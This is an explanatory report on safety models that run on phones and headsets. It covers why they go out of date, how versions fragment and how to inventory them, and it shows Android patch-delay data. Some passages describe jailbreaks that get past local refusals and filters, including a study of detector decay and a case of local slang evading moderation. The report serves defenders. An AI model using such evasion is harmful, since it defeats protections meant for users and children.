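# Version Fragmentation and Update Lag in Safety Models on Phones and Headsets

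## What on-device safety models do and why they go out of date

A safety model is a model trained to detect or block harmful inputs, outputs or content. Online services run these models on their own servers. Phones, headsets and other personal devices now carry small ones that work without contacting a server.

Google Messages, Google's texting app for Android phones, uses an on-device safety model to check pictures for nudity. When a picture arrives and sensitive content warnings are on, the app passes the picture to SafetyCore, a system service that classifies content for apps. If the model estimates that the picture probably shows nudity, the phone blurs it, shows a warning and lets the recipient decide whether to look. The same check runs before the user sends or forwards a picture. Google says that neither the picture nor the result goes to its servers, and that the feature sometimes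 flags harmless pictures and misses nude ones. Apple offers a similar check for children, called Communication Safety, on iPhones, iPads, Macs, watches and the Vision Pro headset.

Many recent phones also contain a small language model that summarises messages or suggests replies, and the makers screen its input and output. The term "safeguard" covers everything on the device that limits harm: the safety model, its rules and thresholds, and the language model's trained refusals.

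### The layers of a local safeguard

Google has described these parts for Gemini Nano, the language model that Android phones run through a system service called AICore. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) lists three layers.

The deepest layer is the model itself. Google trains Gemini Nano to take safety into account, so it may refuse a harmful request even if no other layer blocks it. The next layer is fine-tuning for particular apps. Google does this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Google includes safety examples suited to the app in that training, because fine-tuning for a narrow task could otherwise make the model less cautious. The outermost layer consists of filters, one that checks the prompt before the model runs and another that checks the answer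 before the app receives it.

According to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of an Apple talk for developers, Apple filters both the input and the output of its local model. The input filter screens instructions, prompts and calls to outside tools. The output filter screens responses, even when a harmful input has got past the first filter.

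A harmful prompt therefore has to get past several layers, and a flaw in one does not necessarily defeat the whole safeguard. However, each layer has to be kept up to date separately. A maker can correct a filter without retraining the language model, but correcting the model's own refusals requires changing the model or the weights attached to it.

### Why makers run the checks on the device

Privacy is the reason makers give most often for running these checks on the device, and for encrypted messages it is nearly decisive. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so a server cannot inspect it. A check on the phone looks at the picture after decryption. Android Authority notes that Google's nudity check therefore leaves the encryption of chats intact. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Communication Safety*, Apple likewise wanted to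 interrupt the coercion of minors without reading their messages.

On-device models can also catch threats as they happen. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a feature that listens to phone calls for speech patterns typical of fraud and warns the owner while the caller is still talking. In its work on Chrome, Google found that the average malicious website exists for less than ten minutes. A server that searches the web for bad pages may never find such a site, but a model on the visitor's device can examine it during the visit. Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation also lists offline use and lower running costs as benefits.

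Local checking is not always much faster, however. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a compact safety model to monitor an AI agent that operates a phone's apps. On a current high-end phone chip, it took a median of 4.7 seconds, against 5.1 seconds for a model in the cloud. Because of the phone's limits, the model could also use only a short stretch of the agent's history, although the evidence for a safety decision often lay many steps back.

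Makers that run safety filters on the device give up control after release. When a company replaces a filter on its own server, every user's next request goes through the new version. With on-device filters, the company has to get the new version onto each phone separately. The phone must be switched on, connected and still supported by its maker, and its user must let the update install.

Makers also get little information about their models' failures. Zhang and Couque explain that AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers. Apple receives no signal when its check flags something, and Rijo reports that Apple's licence forbids other apps that use its classifier from sending such results off the device. From version 27 of its systems, Apple lets children report a sender, but the option appears after the phone has detected nudity, so these reports cannot alert Apple to material the model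 missed.

Some designs combine a local model with a server. In Chrome, the local language model produces only signals about a page, and Google's Safe Browsing service uses them to reach a verdict. Google should be able to change how the service weighs those signals without updating every browser, but such designs give up some of the privacy and offline use that justified a local model.

### Three ways a safeguard ages

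A safety model goes out of date because its weights stay fixed after release while the things around it change.

**New attacks appear.** People look for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a language model's refusals. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and ran it unchanged on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

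With the threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in a thousand, the frozen detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks, and the detector retrained every week missed 0.3%. The retraining needed no new human labels because the detector learned from its own earlier classifications.

The exact rate of decay is not a reliable estimate for phones in 2026. The researchers sampled most of the jailbreaks from 76 known templates according to their popularity on one website, and they assumed attackers were unaware of the detector. Attackers who probe it deliberately could do better, and Piet and colleagues expect self-training to fail against a wholly new technique. Self-training would also be hard to reproduce for local safeguards, because it assumes an operator who receives every user's prompts and can replace the detector at any time. A maker of local safeguards has neither advantage.

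A safety model can go out of date because ordinary content changes, even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Slang shifts, people find new targets for insults, and fraudsters invent new stories. Google's *Use Scam Detection* help page warns that "scammers constantly change their tactics", and they presumably do so mainly to fool the person on the phone. As a side effect, a classifier that learned the old stories gets worse at catching scams.

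In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for abusive comments. They trained a classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on later ones. Without an update, it caught 84.5% of the toxic comments; after an update with carefully chosen recent examples, it caught 87.8%. On a separate collection of hate speech, the figures were 71.1% and 85.2%, but people had written that collection with a model in the loop to produce difficult cases, so the difference reflects unfamiliar material more than the passage of time. The 3.3-point gain on news comments may also come partly from the extra training on hard examples.

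Local language can expose a larger weakness. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a moderation model that the Singapore government uses, describes a case in which Singaporean acronyms and slang drew unsafe content from a chatbot. The wording got past both the chatbot's own refusals and a commercial filter. Safety layers can fail together when their training has similar gaps.

**The maker replaces the main model.** The threats stay the same, but the model being protected changes. How much this harms the safety model's performance depends on what it reads. Some safety models read text. Others, called probes, read the main model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Probes need little computation, which suits a phone, but as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out, they work only with the model whose activations they were trained on.

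In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise toxic comments from a language model's internal representations of the text. They then simulated a shift in those representations without changing the probes. ROC-AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The probes' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers came with high confidence, so a maker who monitored only confidence scores would have seen little sign of the problem.

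A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of a text's representation and labels the text toxic if the sum is above zero. The sum's distance from zero is its confidence score, so noise can produce a wrong label with high confidence by pushing the sum far to the wrong side of zero.

The experiment used artificial noise, though, not a real model update, and the noise may have been stronger than reported. Sahoo and colleagues equate the level at which the classifiers failed, 0.02, with a rotation of about one degree. But their formula for random noise adds that much to each coordinate independently. Across 896 coordinates, the total displacement is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, a rotation of roughly 30 degrees. The result shows that a probe can fail silently, but makers still have to measure how far a routine update moves the representations in their own models.

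Fine-tuned layers depend on the main model just as closely. Apple used to let app developers train adapters, small LoRA blocks that gave its local model new skills. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit, because each version matched a particular range of system versions. The page also marks the toolkit as incompatible with system version 27. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked for a new version and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters. A developer who had trained an adapter to make the model more cautious would lose that layer on every phone that updated to version 27 and keep it on phones that did not.

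A filter that reads only text does not have this dependence, but the safeguard as a whole still does, because a new main model may refuse different requests. Apple tells developers that the local model changes when a user installs version 27 and that they should retest their prompts.

### Who wants the update

Whether a fix reaches a device depends partly on whom the safeguard works against.

The threat is often an outsider, such as a fraudster on the phone, a stranger sending nude pictures, or a malicious website. The device's owner is the target, and so has good reason to want the newest version. Google's scam detection for calls is off by default, so its users have chosen to be protected. If their phones lack a fix, the likely causes are neglect, full storage, or a maker that has stopped supporting the phone.

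In other cases the owner is the adversary. A better filter doesn't help someone who wants a local language model to write what it normally refuses, or a teenager who wants to send a picture that the phone would stop. Such a person may not currently need an attack. Google lets adults and unsupervised teenagers turn off its nudity warnings, and its *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* page only "recommends" keeping the service installed.

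Britain intends to make nudity blocking mandatory on children's devices. In June 2026, the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* called on Apple and Google to block nudity across the whole device, on phones already in use as well as new ones. In September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the companies' commitments fell short and that the government would legislate (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). The government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* sets out the principle that taking, viewing or sending nude images must be impossible for anyone under 18, and that only an adult who has verified their age may lift the block. Phones already in use would have to receive the block as an update, and some of their users would prefer not to have it.

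How much protection a fix provides depends on who is trying to get past the filter, as well as on how many devices install it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 devices install a fix. Against an outsider who picks victims at random, it would protect 95% of them. But if 5 of every 100 users want to evade the filter on their own devices, and theirs are the five devices without the fix, it would stop none of them.

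An outsider can also act through an unwilling owner. A blackmailer who has gained a child's trust, or frightened the child, can tell the child to switch the check off or put off the update. The adult in charge may also be the danger. Rijo recounts that when Apple announced its feature in 2021, more than 90 organisations objected that an abusive adult could control the family's settings. Before launch, Apple dropped its plan to notify parents. Who holds a device, who controls its settings and whom the safeguard protects are therefore separate questions.

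### Version fragmentation and update lag

Version fragmentation means that many versions of the same safeguard are in use at the same time. For example, what Communication Safety checks on a child's iPhone depends on the iOS version, so a parent who knows only that the feature is on does not know what it checks. According to Apple and Rijo, on iOS 16 it checks only still images in Messages. On iOS 18, it also checks videos and several other apps, and a child under 13 needs a parent's passcode to open what it flags. On iOS 27, it also detects gore and violence.

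Update lag is the time from the discovery of a weakness until a given device runs the fix. It includes the time the maker takes to build, test and release the fix, and the device's delay in installing it. A fleet can have a lot of fragmentation and little lag, or the reverse, though people tend to speak of them as one problem.

This example uses three imaginary fleets and three versions of a safeguard, all with the same newly discovered weakness. A simple measure of fragmentation is the chance that two devices picked at random run different versions. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of devices running each version, that chance is 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃²).

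| Fleet | Versions in use at discovery | What the maker does | Fragmentation | Update lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 2 and 3, a third of devices each | Repairs all three versions; every device runs its repair on day 3 | 67% | 3 days |
| South | Version 3 only | Needs 90 days to build a fix; every device runs it on day 93 | 0% | 93 days |
| East | 1, 2 and 3, a third of devices each | Repairs version 3 only, by day 3; the other devices never change | 67% | 3 days for a third of devices, no end for the rest |

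North is fragmented but well maintained. Real fleets can be fragmented in ways that no update will remove. For example, Google's scam detection for calls runs on Gemini Nano on the Pixel 9 and later phones, and on other models on older ones. South would pass any inspection that only counted versions, yet all its devices remain vulnerable to the attack for three months. North and East are equally fragmented on the day of discovery, but they differ in whether the maker repairs old versions or only the newest.

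Lag is easiest to measure for a new attack, because someone discovers it on a particular day. For new slang, lag can be measured only from when someone tests the safety model on recent material and notices the decline. Devices that update late are usually the less protected ones, but the reverse is true when a new main model arrives before a safety model that fits it. The devices that update first then lose protection first, while those that lag keep a compatible main model and safety model for a while longer.

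## Finding out which version runs on which device

To measure update lag or count the devices that lack a fix, you need to know which versions those devices run. How to find out depends on the delivery route, meaning how a new version reaches the device. A safeguard can arrive as part of a system update, through a system service that updates on its own, inside an app, or as a model file that an app downloads.

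One phone often uses several of these routes at once. A messaging app might run its own downloaded safety model alongside a language model that came with the operating system, and the two will update on different days. An inventory therefore needs a line for each part of the safeguard on each type of device. Each line should record who ships the update, what makes the device fetch it, which devices can receive it, and whether software can read the version. Whether software can read the version is often the hardest of these to find out.

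### System updates

Apple builds its local language model into the operating system, so a new model comes with a system update. A device installs the update when the owner agrees or has automatic updates switched on. Only devices that can run both the new system version and Apple's AI features get the new model. Apple delivers the model this way to iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

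Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists two model changes in 2026. Apple announced the first in February, with version 26.4 of its operating systems, and the second in June, with version 27. Both apply to visionOS, which runs on Apple's headset.

In the June 2026 Apple Developer Forums thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a developer asked how an app could detect the active model and whether it could pin it, meaning keep using one version after a newer one arrives. An Apple engineer answered that neither was possible at that time and recommended using Apple's Evaluations framework, a testing tool, to catch changes in behaviour after each update.

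Developers therefore infer the model from the system version. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* shows how to do this with an availability check, a line of code that tests whether the device runs at least a given version. Extended to version 27, the check looks like this:

```swift
if #available(iOS 27, visionOS 27, *) {
    // the model that came with version 27
} else if #available(iOS 26.4, visionOS 26.4, *) {
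    // the model that came with version 26.4
} else {
    // the model in 26.0 to 26.3
}
```

An app has to check for the newest version first, because a phone on version 27 also passes the test for 26.4. An app that still checks only for 26.4 will group the models from both versions together.

Until version 27, it was fairly safe to infer which model an Apple device ran from its system version, because every supported device on a given version had the same model. Version 27 split devices between two models. In Apple Developer Forums' *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple designer explained that the most powerful devices would run AFM 3 Core Advanced and all the others AFM 3 Core. The first group consists of the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the Vision Pro with the M5 chip, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory.

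According to Apple, AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Two phones that both report iOS 27 may run different models, so they may refuse different prompts, and a jailbreak that works on one may fail on the other. An app can narrow down which model a phone is running by recording the phone's hardware model along with its system version.

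The filters around the model are harder to identify. In February 2026, Apple also announced improved guardrails, its term for the filters, that were less likely to block harmless content. Apple mentioned version 26.4 when it announced the new model but gave no version for the new guardrails. A developer can guess that the two arrived together but can't confirm it for a particular phone. Apple also uses separate guardrail models for different languages, so English-speaking and Korean-speaking users with identical phones may have different filters. An inventory for Apple devices should therefore include the language.

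A developer can fill some of these gaps by running a fixed set of prompts on one device of each type, storing the answers and comparing them after every update. Apple advises making this record before the model changes, because developers can compare the new model with the older one only during the beta period. If many users are still on 26.3, it makes sense to keep a test phone on 26.3. However, such a test shows only how one phone behaves. A developer who applies the result to a customer's phone is still assuming that phones with the same system version, hardware and language have the same filters.

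### System services

A system service is a background program that other apps call on. Google updates its Android services separately from the operating system, so a fix does not have to wait for Samsung or Xiaomi to prepare a system update. These services include SafetyCore, which classifies pictures for Google Messages, and AICore, which runs Gemini Nano (9to5Google, 2026). The phone's owner can check the version of either one and manually start an update on its App info page in settings.

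Google supports the SafetyCore service on Android 9 and later, which includes many phones that stopped receiving system updates years ago. But SafetyCore does nothing until an app asks it to classify something. A phone with the newest SafetyCore and no app that uses it has no added protection, so the inventory must also list the version of the calling app.

SafetyCore's version number can be read, though one release can include several files. APKMirror, a site that keeps copies of Android apps, lists three variants of one release in its entry *Android System SafetyCore 1.0.881358635* (2026). At least two of them share a second, shorter number, 15630. Someone comparing two phones needs to use the same type of number for both.

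It is hard to learn what changed between releases. APKMirror dates these builds to March 2026, but Google's system services release notes for that month have no entry for SafetyCore. Version numbers show that two phones run different builds, but not whether those builds differ in what they detect.

Since May 2026, Google has recorded each new production version of its Android apps in a public transparency log, according to its *Evolving Verifiable Trust*. Each entry contains the app's package name, its version number, a hash of the app file and a label for the type of hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The log is append-only, so outsiders can detect if Google removes or alters an entry. One of the logs still contains a test entry that Google added by mistake and cannot delete.

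An auditor who copies an app file from a phone can hash it and check against the log that Google released exactly that file. The log can also provide a list of versions that might be in use, which is a good starting point for an inventory, but it does not include the number of devices running each one.

By November 2026, Google had closed its log for system services to new entries. It had also archived an earlier edition of its log for product apps, with about 1.8 million entries. The current edition of the product-app log is still open, so it is the natural place to look first for a recent SafetyCore release.

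A log entry also covers only the app file, so the app's hash does not identify a model that a service downloads after installation. This is a serious limitation for AICore. Bayton's *AICore*, a page in a database of preinstalled Android apps, lists AICore files of between 1.4 and 5.4 MB. Gemini Nano takes up gigabytes, so it cannot be inside them.

AICore downloads Gemini Nano and its updates without involving app developers. Google says AICore has no direct internet access and downloads models through a separate service, Private Compute Services. If someone has disabled that service, the phone presumably cannot get a new model, even if AICore is up to date. The inventory should also include the version of Private Compute Services.

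Jetstream's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services* reports that around 10 June 2026 Google moved AICore, previously an ordinary Play Store app, to the system services. The version that Jetstream saw arrive that day begins with 20260430, apparently a date six weeks earlier. If so, the number shows roughly when Google prepared the build, and someone who reads it as an installation date will underestimate the delay.

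Some safety changes come through AICore itself. 9to5Google's *What’s new in Android’s July 2026 Google System Updates* (2026) reproduces Google's notes for that month, which list an AICore update with "changes to safety filtering for features with streaming output". Streaming output is text that appears piece by piece while the model is still writing, so a filter has to check it before the answer is complete. A person responsible for a safeguard needs to track this kind of change, but the AICore entry has no version number, although the entries for Google Play services and the Play Store do. A developer can read the AICore version on a phone and still not know whether the phone has the July change. 9to5Google also warns that some listed features take months to launch fully.

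The version of Gemini Nano is easier to find because an app can call the function getBaseModelName(), which returns the version on that device. The table below shows the versions that Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* listed in November 2026 for apps that send the model their own prompts. Googlebooks are computers that also run AICore.

| Maker | nano-v2 | nano-v3 | nano-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
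| Acer, ASUS, Dell, HP | – | Googlebooks | – |
| Google | – | Pixel 9, 9 Pro, 9 Pro XL, 9 Pro Fold; Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL, 10 Pro Fold | Pixel 11, 11 Pro, 11 Pro XL, 11 Pro Fold |
| Honor | Magic V5, Magic 7, Magic 7 Pro | Magic 8 Pro | – |
| iQOO | 13 | 15 | – |
| Lenovo | – | Idea Tab Pro Gen 2, Legion Tab Gen 5, Googlebook 15 | – |
| Motorola | Razr 60 Ultra, Razr Ultra 2025 | Signature | – |
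| OnePlus | 13, 13s | 15, 15R | – |
| OPPO | Find N5 | Find X8, X8 Pro, X9, X9 Pro; Reno 14 Pro, 15 Pro, 15 Pro Mini, 15 Pro Max | – |
| POCO | F7 Ultra, F8 Pro, F8 Ultra, X7 Pro, X8 Pro | – | – |
| realme | GT 7 Pro | GT 7T | – |
| Samsung | Galaxy Z Fold7, Z TriFold | Galaxy S26, S26+, S26 Ultra | Galaxy Z Flip8, Z Fold8, Z Fold8 Ultra |
| Sharp | – | AQUOS R11 | – |
| Sony | – | Xperia 1 VIII | – |
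| vivo | X200 FE, T4 Ultra | X200, X200 Pro, X200T, X300, X300 Pro | – |
| Xiaomi | 14T Pro, 15, 15 Ultra, 15T, 15T Pro, 17, 17 Ultra, Pad Mini | – | – |

Twenty-seven device models run nano-v2, 39 run nano-v3 and 7 run nano-v4. A phone's age is a poor guide to its version. The Xiaomi 17 has nano-v2, while the older Pixel 9 has nano-v3. The version can also differ within a product family, as it does between vivo's X200 and X200 FE.

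The list also changes. In July 2026, Google still listed the Pixel 9 phones under nano-v2, so they seem to have moved to nano-v3 between July and November. Nano-v3 came out on the Pixel 10 in August 2025 (Chang, Huang and Yan, *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, 2025), so the Pixel 9 got it about a year later. A Pixel 9 that has not yet downloaded the new model presumably still runs the old one. The list shows which version Google supports on a type of phone, but only an API call on the phone itself shows which version that phone has. Checking the phone's storage is not a substitute, because AICore can keep the old model beside the new one for up to three days, according to 9to5Google.

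The list gives no Nano version for Samsung's three Galaxy S25 phones, the Honor 400 Pro, or vivo's X Fold3 Pro and X Fold5, although Google supports ready-made features such as summarisation on all of them. The S25 was Samsung's main phone of 2025, so this could leave many devices in a developer's inventory without a known version.

Even when the call succeeds, getBaseModelName() identifies only the base model, as its name suggests. Google adds LoRA adapters only for features where its tests show a need, according to Chang and colleagues. Two phones could return the same name but have different adapters or filters. The inventory should therefore list the AICore version next to the model name, as the best available clue to the adapters and filters.

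### Models inside apps and models that apps download

A developer who ships a safety model with an app knows much more about the model than one who relies on a device's built-in AI. The developer decides when to release a new version, an app store delivers it, and the app can report exactly which version it contains. The model can reach any device that meets the app's minimum requirements, including phones whose built-in AI is out of date or missing.

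Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which Meta released in late 2024, was an early safety model small enough to run on a phone. It is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Meta compressed its weights, which cut the model to 440 MB, about a seventh of its earlier size, with similar or better moderation scores. It begins to answer within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Android phone's processor.

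Later models vary widely in size. Meta's Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters, which take up about 6 GB even at half a byte each, too much for most phones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from the same year, includes a version with only 0.6 billion. Shieldstral, a newer safety model from the French company Mistral, can also check images. litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B* is a conversion of it for phones, tested on an iPhone 17 Pro with iOS 27. Its smallest file is 2.2 GiB, more than five times the size of the 2024 Llama Guard model, and the model classifies a short text in about 1.8 seconds once it is running.

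Files of this size are awkward to include in an app. Apple told developers to host even its LoRA adapters, at about 160 MB each, on a server instead of in the app, so that each device would download only the one it needed. A separate download also lets the developer replace the model without releasing a new app. But the inventory can then no longer identify the safety model from the app version, because two phones with the same app may have different models if one has not finished its download. The app should report the hash of the model file it has loaded.

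Shieldstral's policy text needs its own version number in addition to the hash. The model answers one yes-or-no question about a text, and the app supplies both the question and the policy in ordinary language each time. A developer can therefore change what the safeguard blocks without changing the weights. litert-community found that, with a broad question about whether a text was unsafe, roughly 22% of the texts the model flagged were harmless, and that this share changes substantially with the wording of the question.

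The choice of file and processor has a smaller effect. litert-community offers the text model at two levels of compression. Only the smaller file fits within an iPhone app's usual memory limit, so an app might use one file on phones and another on laptops. On 200 test texts, the smaller file's verdicts differed from the original model's in four cases on the main processor and five on the graphics processor, all of them borderline. Developers who use the standard threshold can mostly ignore these differences, but those who set their own should record which processor the model runs on, because switching processors shifts the scores more than the extra compression does.

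Publishers cannot recall open-weight models such as Llama Guard and Shieldstral, because anyone can download the files and the copies run without contacting the publisher. Meta or Mistral can release a better version, add a warning or delete the original download, but none of this changes the copies already on other people's computers and phones. Shieldstral's licence, Apache 2.0, also gives users a permanent right to use the model as long as they follow its terms.

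The publisher usually cannot find the copies either. People convert and compress open models and publish the results under new names, and each conversion has a new hash. litert-community's version of Shieldstral is one such copy. If Mistral fixed a weakness, someone would have to convert the new model, each app developer would have to adopt the conversion, and each phone would have to download it. A developer can replace the copy in its own app, but if it has abandoned the app, the old model stays in use as long as people keep the app.

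### Headsets and glasses

Identifying the model on a Vision Pro works much like it does on an iPhone. The system version shows which generation of Apple's model the headset has, and in version 27 the chip shows which of the two models it runs. AFM 3 Core Advanced runs on a Vision Pro with the M5 chip but not on earlier ones.

Meta's Quest headsets run Horizon OS, Meta's own Android-based system, which lacks Google's system services, so fixes that Google sends through SafetyCore or AICore do not reach them. As of 2025, Meta released each system update gradually and sent it directly to headsets over Wi-Fi, while apps updated separately through Meta's store. Owners could find the system version in the headset's settings.

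As of 2025, Meta's smart glasses received system software through the Meta AI app on the paired phone, and Meta's servers did most of the processing needed to answer questions. Meta can correct a filter on its servers for every user at once, but a correction to the software on the glasses has to wait until the owner's phone connects to them. An inventory for glasses should therefore list the glasses, the phone app and the server separately.

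None of these version numbers identifies a safety model. A developer can record the Horizon OS and app versions, but would have to ask Meta whether a particular update changed a filter. Google's device list doesn't help, because it gives no Gemini Nano version for any headset or glasses. If a Quest developer needs to be able to verify a safeguard's version, the most dependable choice is a safety model bundled with the app.

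### Counting the devices

There appears to be no public count of devices by safety-model version. AppGoblin's *Android System SafetyCore* puts total installations of SafetyCore at about 2.9 billion in May 2026 but does not break them down by version. It also estimates 127.6 million monthly active users, a figure that is hard to interpret because SafetyCore has no screen of its own and runs only when another app calls it.

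Bayton offers more detail about far fewer phones. Its AICore page has 67 observations from contributed devices, sorted by phone model and Android version but not by the version of AICore or Gemini Nano. The Pixel 9 Pro XL accounts for 23 of them. The page is useful for confirming that a particular phone has AICore, but not for calculating market shares.

Google and Apple can know much more because their servers deliver the updates. Everyone else has to count their own users. An app can send its developer a short record containing the system version, hardware model, language, AICore version, Nano version, the hash of its own safety model and its policy version. The record doesn't need to include the user's prompts or pictures, so developers can count versions without giving up the privacy that justified a local model.

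Such a count covers only devices that connect. A phone that has been offline for two months sends no record and downloads no fix, so the missing devices are more likely to have old versions. The developer should list the number of installations that have stopped reporting next to the table.

### A sample inventory

Suppose a study app summarises pages for students. On phones it uses the built-in language model, and on the Quest it sends the page to a server. On every device, it checks text with its own safety model, which it downloads separately. The current version of the safety model is 4. This month, 100,000 devices sent a record and another 12,000 installations sent none.

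| Device type | Devices | Built-in language model | How the developer knows | Who updates it, and how | App's own safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro, iOS 27 | 30,000 | AFM 3 Core Advanced | Infers it from system version and hardware | Apple, by system update | Version 4 |
| iPhone 16, iOS 26.3 | 20,000 | Apple's model for 26.0 to 26.3 | Infers it from system version | Apple, by system update | Version 4 |
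| Pixel 9 | 15,000 | nano-v3 on 12,000; nano-v2 on 3,000 | Reads it with getBaseModelName() | Google, through AICore | Version 4 |
| Galaxy S25 | 25,000 | Gemini Nano, version unknown | Google lists no version, and the app has not recorded one | Google, through AICore | Version 4 on 22,000; version 3 on 3,000 |
| Quest 3 | 10,000 | None in use | Controls the server that writes the summaries | Not applicable | Version 3 |

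If someone finds a weakness in version 3 of the app's own safety model, the developer can count 13,000 affected devices (3,000 Galaxy phones and 10,000 headsets). An unknown number of the silent installations are also affected.

A jailbreak that works only on nano-v2 would be harder to assess. At least 3,000 Pixel phones would be vulnerable, and the 25,000 Galaxy phones may be too, so the total among the reporting devices could be anywhere from 3,000 to 28,000. The developer's next step would be to call getBaseModelName() on a Galaxy S25 and, if it returns a version, add the call to the app's monthly record.

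## How long updates have taken to reach phones

An inventory shows which versions devices run today. To estimate how long the old ones will stay in use, a maker also needs to know how earlier updates spread. There appears to be no public record of this for safety models. The best substitute is the record of Android security patches, because researchers have measured the delays caused by phone makers, carriers and owners. Counts of the Android and iOS versions in use give a rougher idea of how fast a new operating system version spreads.

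### One fix and its route to a phone

Android includes SQLite, a small database engine whose developers fixed a security flaw in late June 2025. *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (divested.dev, 2026) reports that Android 16 still contained an older SQLite on 2 October. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, received a correction from the paper's author and quickly moved to a repaired SQLite release. Google published its own fix, a move to the same release, on 1 June 2026, 339 days after the original repair. Phone makers still had to send it out.

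An Android fix can pass through five sets of hands:

1. Google lists the flaw and its fix in the Android Security Bulletin, usually on the first Monday of the month. Phone and chip makers traditionally got a private copy about 30 days earlier, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025).
2. Chip makers such as Qualcomm supply fixes for their own components. The SQLite flaw did not need this step.
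3. The phone maker adds the fixes to its own version of Android and tests the result on its models.
4. The mobile carrier often tests the update too, and approves it.
5. The phone downloads the update over the air, meaning over a network and without a cable, and installs it, often after asking the owner.

Google makes the Pixel phones itself and updates them directly, so their fixes skip most of the third and fourth steps.

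An Android phone's security patch level is a date that shows which security fixes it has. According to the Android Open Source Project (2025), through which Google publishes Android's code, a phone with level 2025-12-05 or later has the fixes for everything in the December 2025 bulletin. A bulletin can also have a lower level, ending in 01, which covers Android's own components but not the chip makers'. Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the 01 level. Neither level requires fixes for flaws that appear only in a phone maker's own bulletin (Android Open Source Project, 2025).

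The security patch date shown on a phone has sometimes been wrong. ITPro's *Android phone makers allegedly lied about missed security patches* describes a 2018 investigation in which the security firm SRL found that some phones lacked patches their makers had reported as present. Samsung and Sony had missed only a few patches over two years, while ZTE and TCL had missed more. The date can also understate a phone's protection, since Google updates some components separately. Sharma (2026), in *That security patch date on your Android phone*, reports that apps can now check individual components, so a phone with the relevant fix can count as protected even if its overall date is old.

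### What makers, carriers and owners add

*Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) provides the most complete measurement of the later steps. It compares the dates of the 53 monthly bulletins from August 2015 to December 2019 with those of 1,867 announcements in which the four largest US carriers released an update for a particular model. The median announcement came 24 days after the bulletin.

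For the last step, the researchers used the 2019 logs of a US social network whose app reported each phone's build number. They matched 877,499 devices to carrier announcements, and the new build first appeared in a device's logs a median of 11 days after the announcement.

Owners probably installed updates faster than those 11 days suggest. They opened the app only about once every six days, so the logs recorded many updates late. Makers and carriers also seem to have used staged rollouts, gradually releasing each update to more phones over about two weeks, so some owners could not have installed it on the first day. By day 14, about 70% of the devices had updated.

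However, the 11-day figure covers only devices that did update. It estimates the adoption half-life, the time in which half of the devices that will ever install an update have installed it. It does not measure the non-updating share, the fraction of devices that never will. For system upgrades, Jones and colleagues report that 11.9% of a group of newer phones still ran Android 8 at the end of 2019, which they treat as a rough estimate of the share of owners who do not upgrade. Some of those owners may never have been offered an upgrade.

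The 24-day figure is similarly incomplete because it covers only the updates that makers released. The average model received 35% of the monthly bulletins. Android updates are cumulative, so a phone eventually gets the fixes from a bulletin its maker skipped, but late. If a phone misses the January and February bulletins and receives March's on 25 March, the study's recorded delay would be 24 days, although the January fixes took 83. If a maker ships every third bulletin, fixes wait an extra month on average.

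Jones and colleagues also studied what affects how quickly updates arrive. Delays differed by carrier. For Motorola phones, the median was 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 days on AT&T. Older models got fewer updates, but those updates arrived no later than the ones for newer models. The severity of the flaws being fixed made no clear difference, so an urgent fix to a safety model may not reach phones any faster than an ordinary one.

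Acar and colleagues covered more countries and more of each phone's life. They collected about 367,000 official update records from 2014 to 2023 for 599 devices by Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google, though 97% of the records are for Samsung devices. They measured the time from a patch level's publication until the maker's firmware containing it was ready, which excludes any time owners then took to install it.

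Samsung moves many phones from monthly to quarterly and then to twice-yearly support as they age. The delay grows at each stage, as the table shows. (The paper's introduction gives 41 and 63 days for the last two stages, and its results section gives 42 and 62.)

| Study | Phones | What the researchers measured | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Four US carriers, 2015–2019 | Bulletin to carrier announcement | 24 days (median) |
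| Jones and colleagues | Same carriers, 2019 | Announcement to new build on the phone | 11 days (median) |
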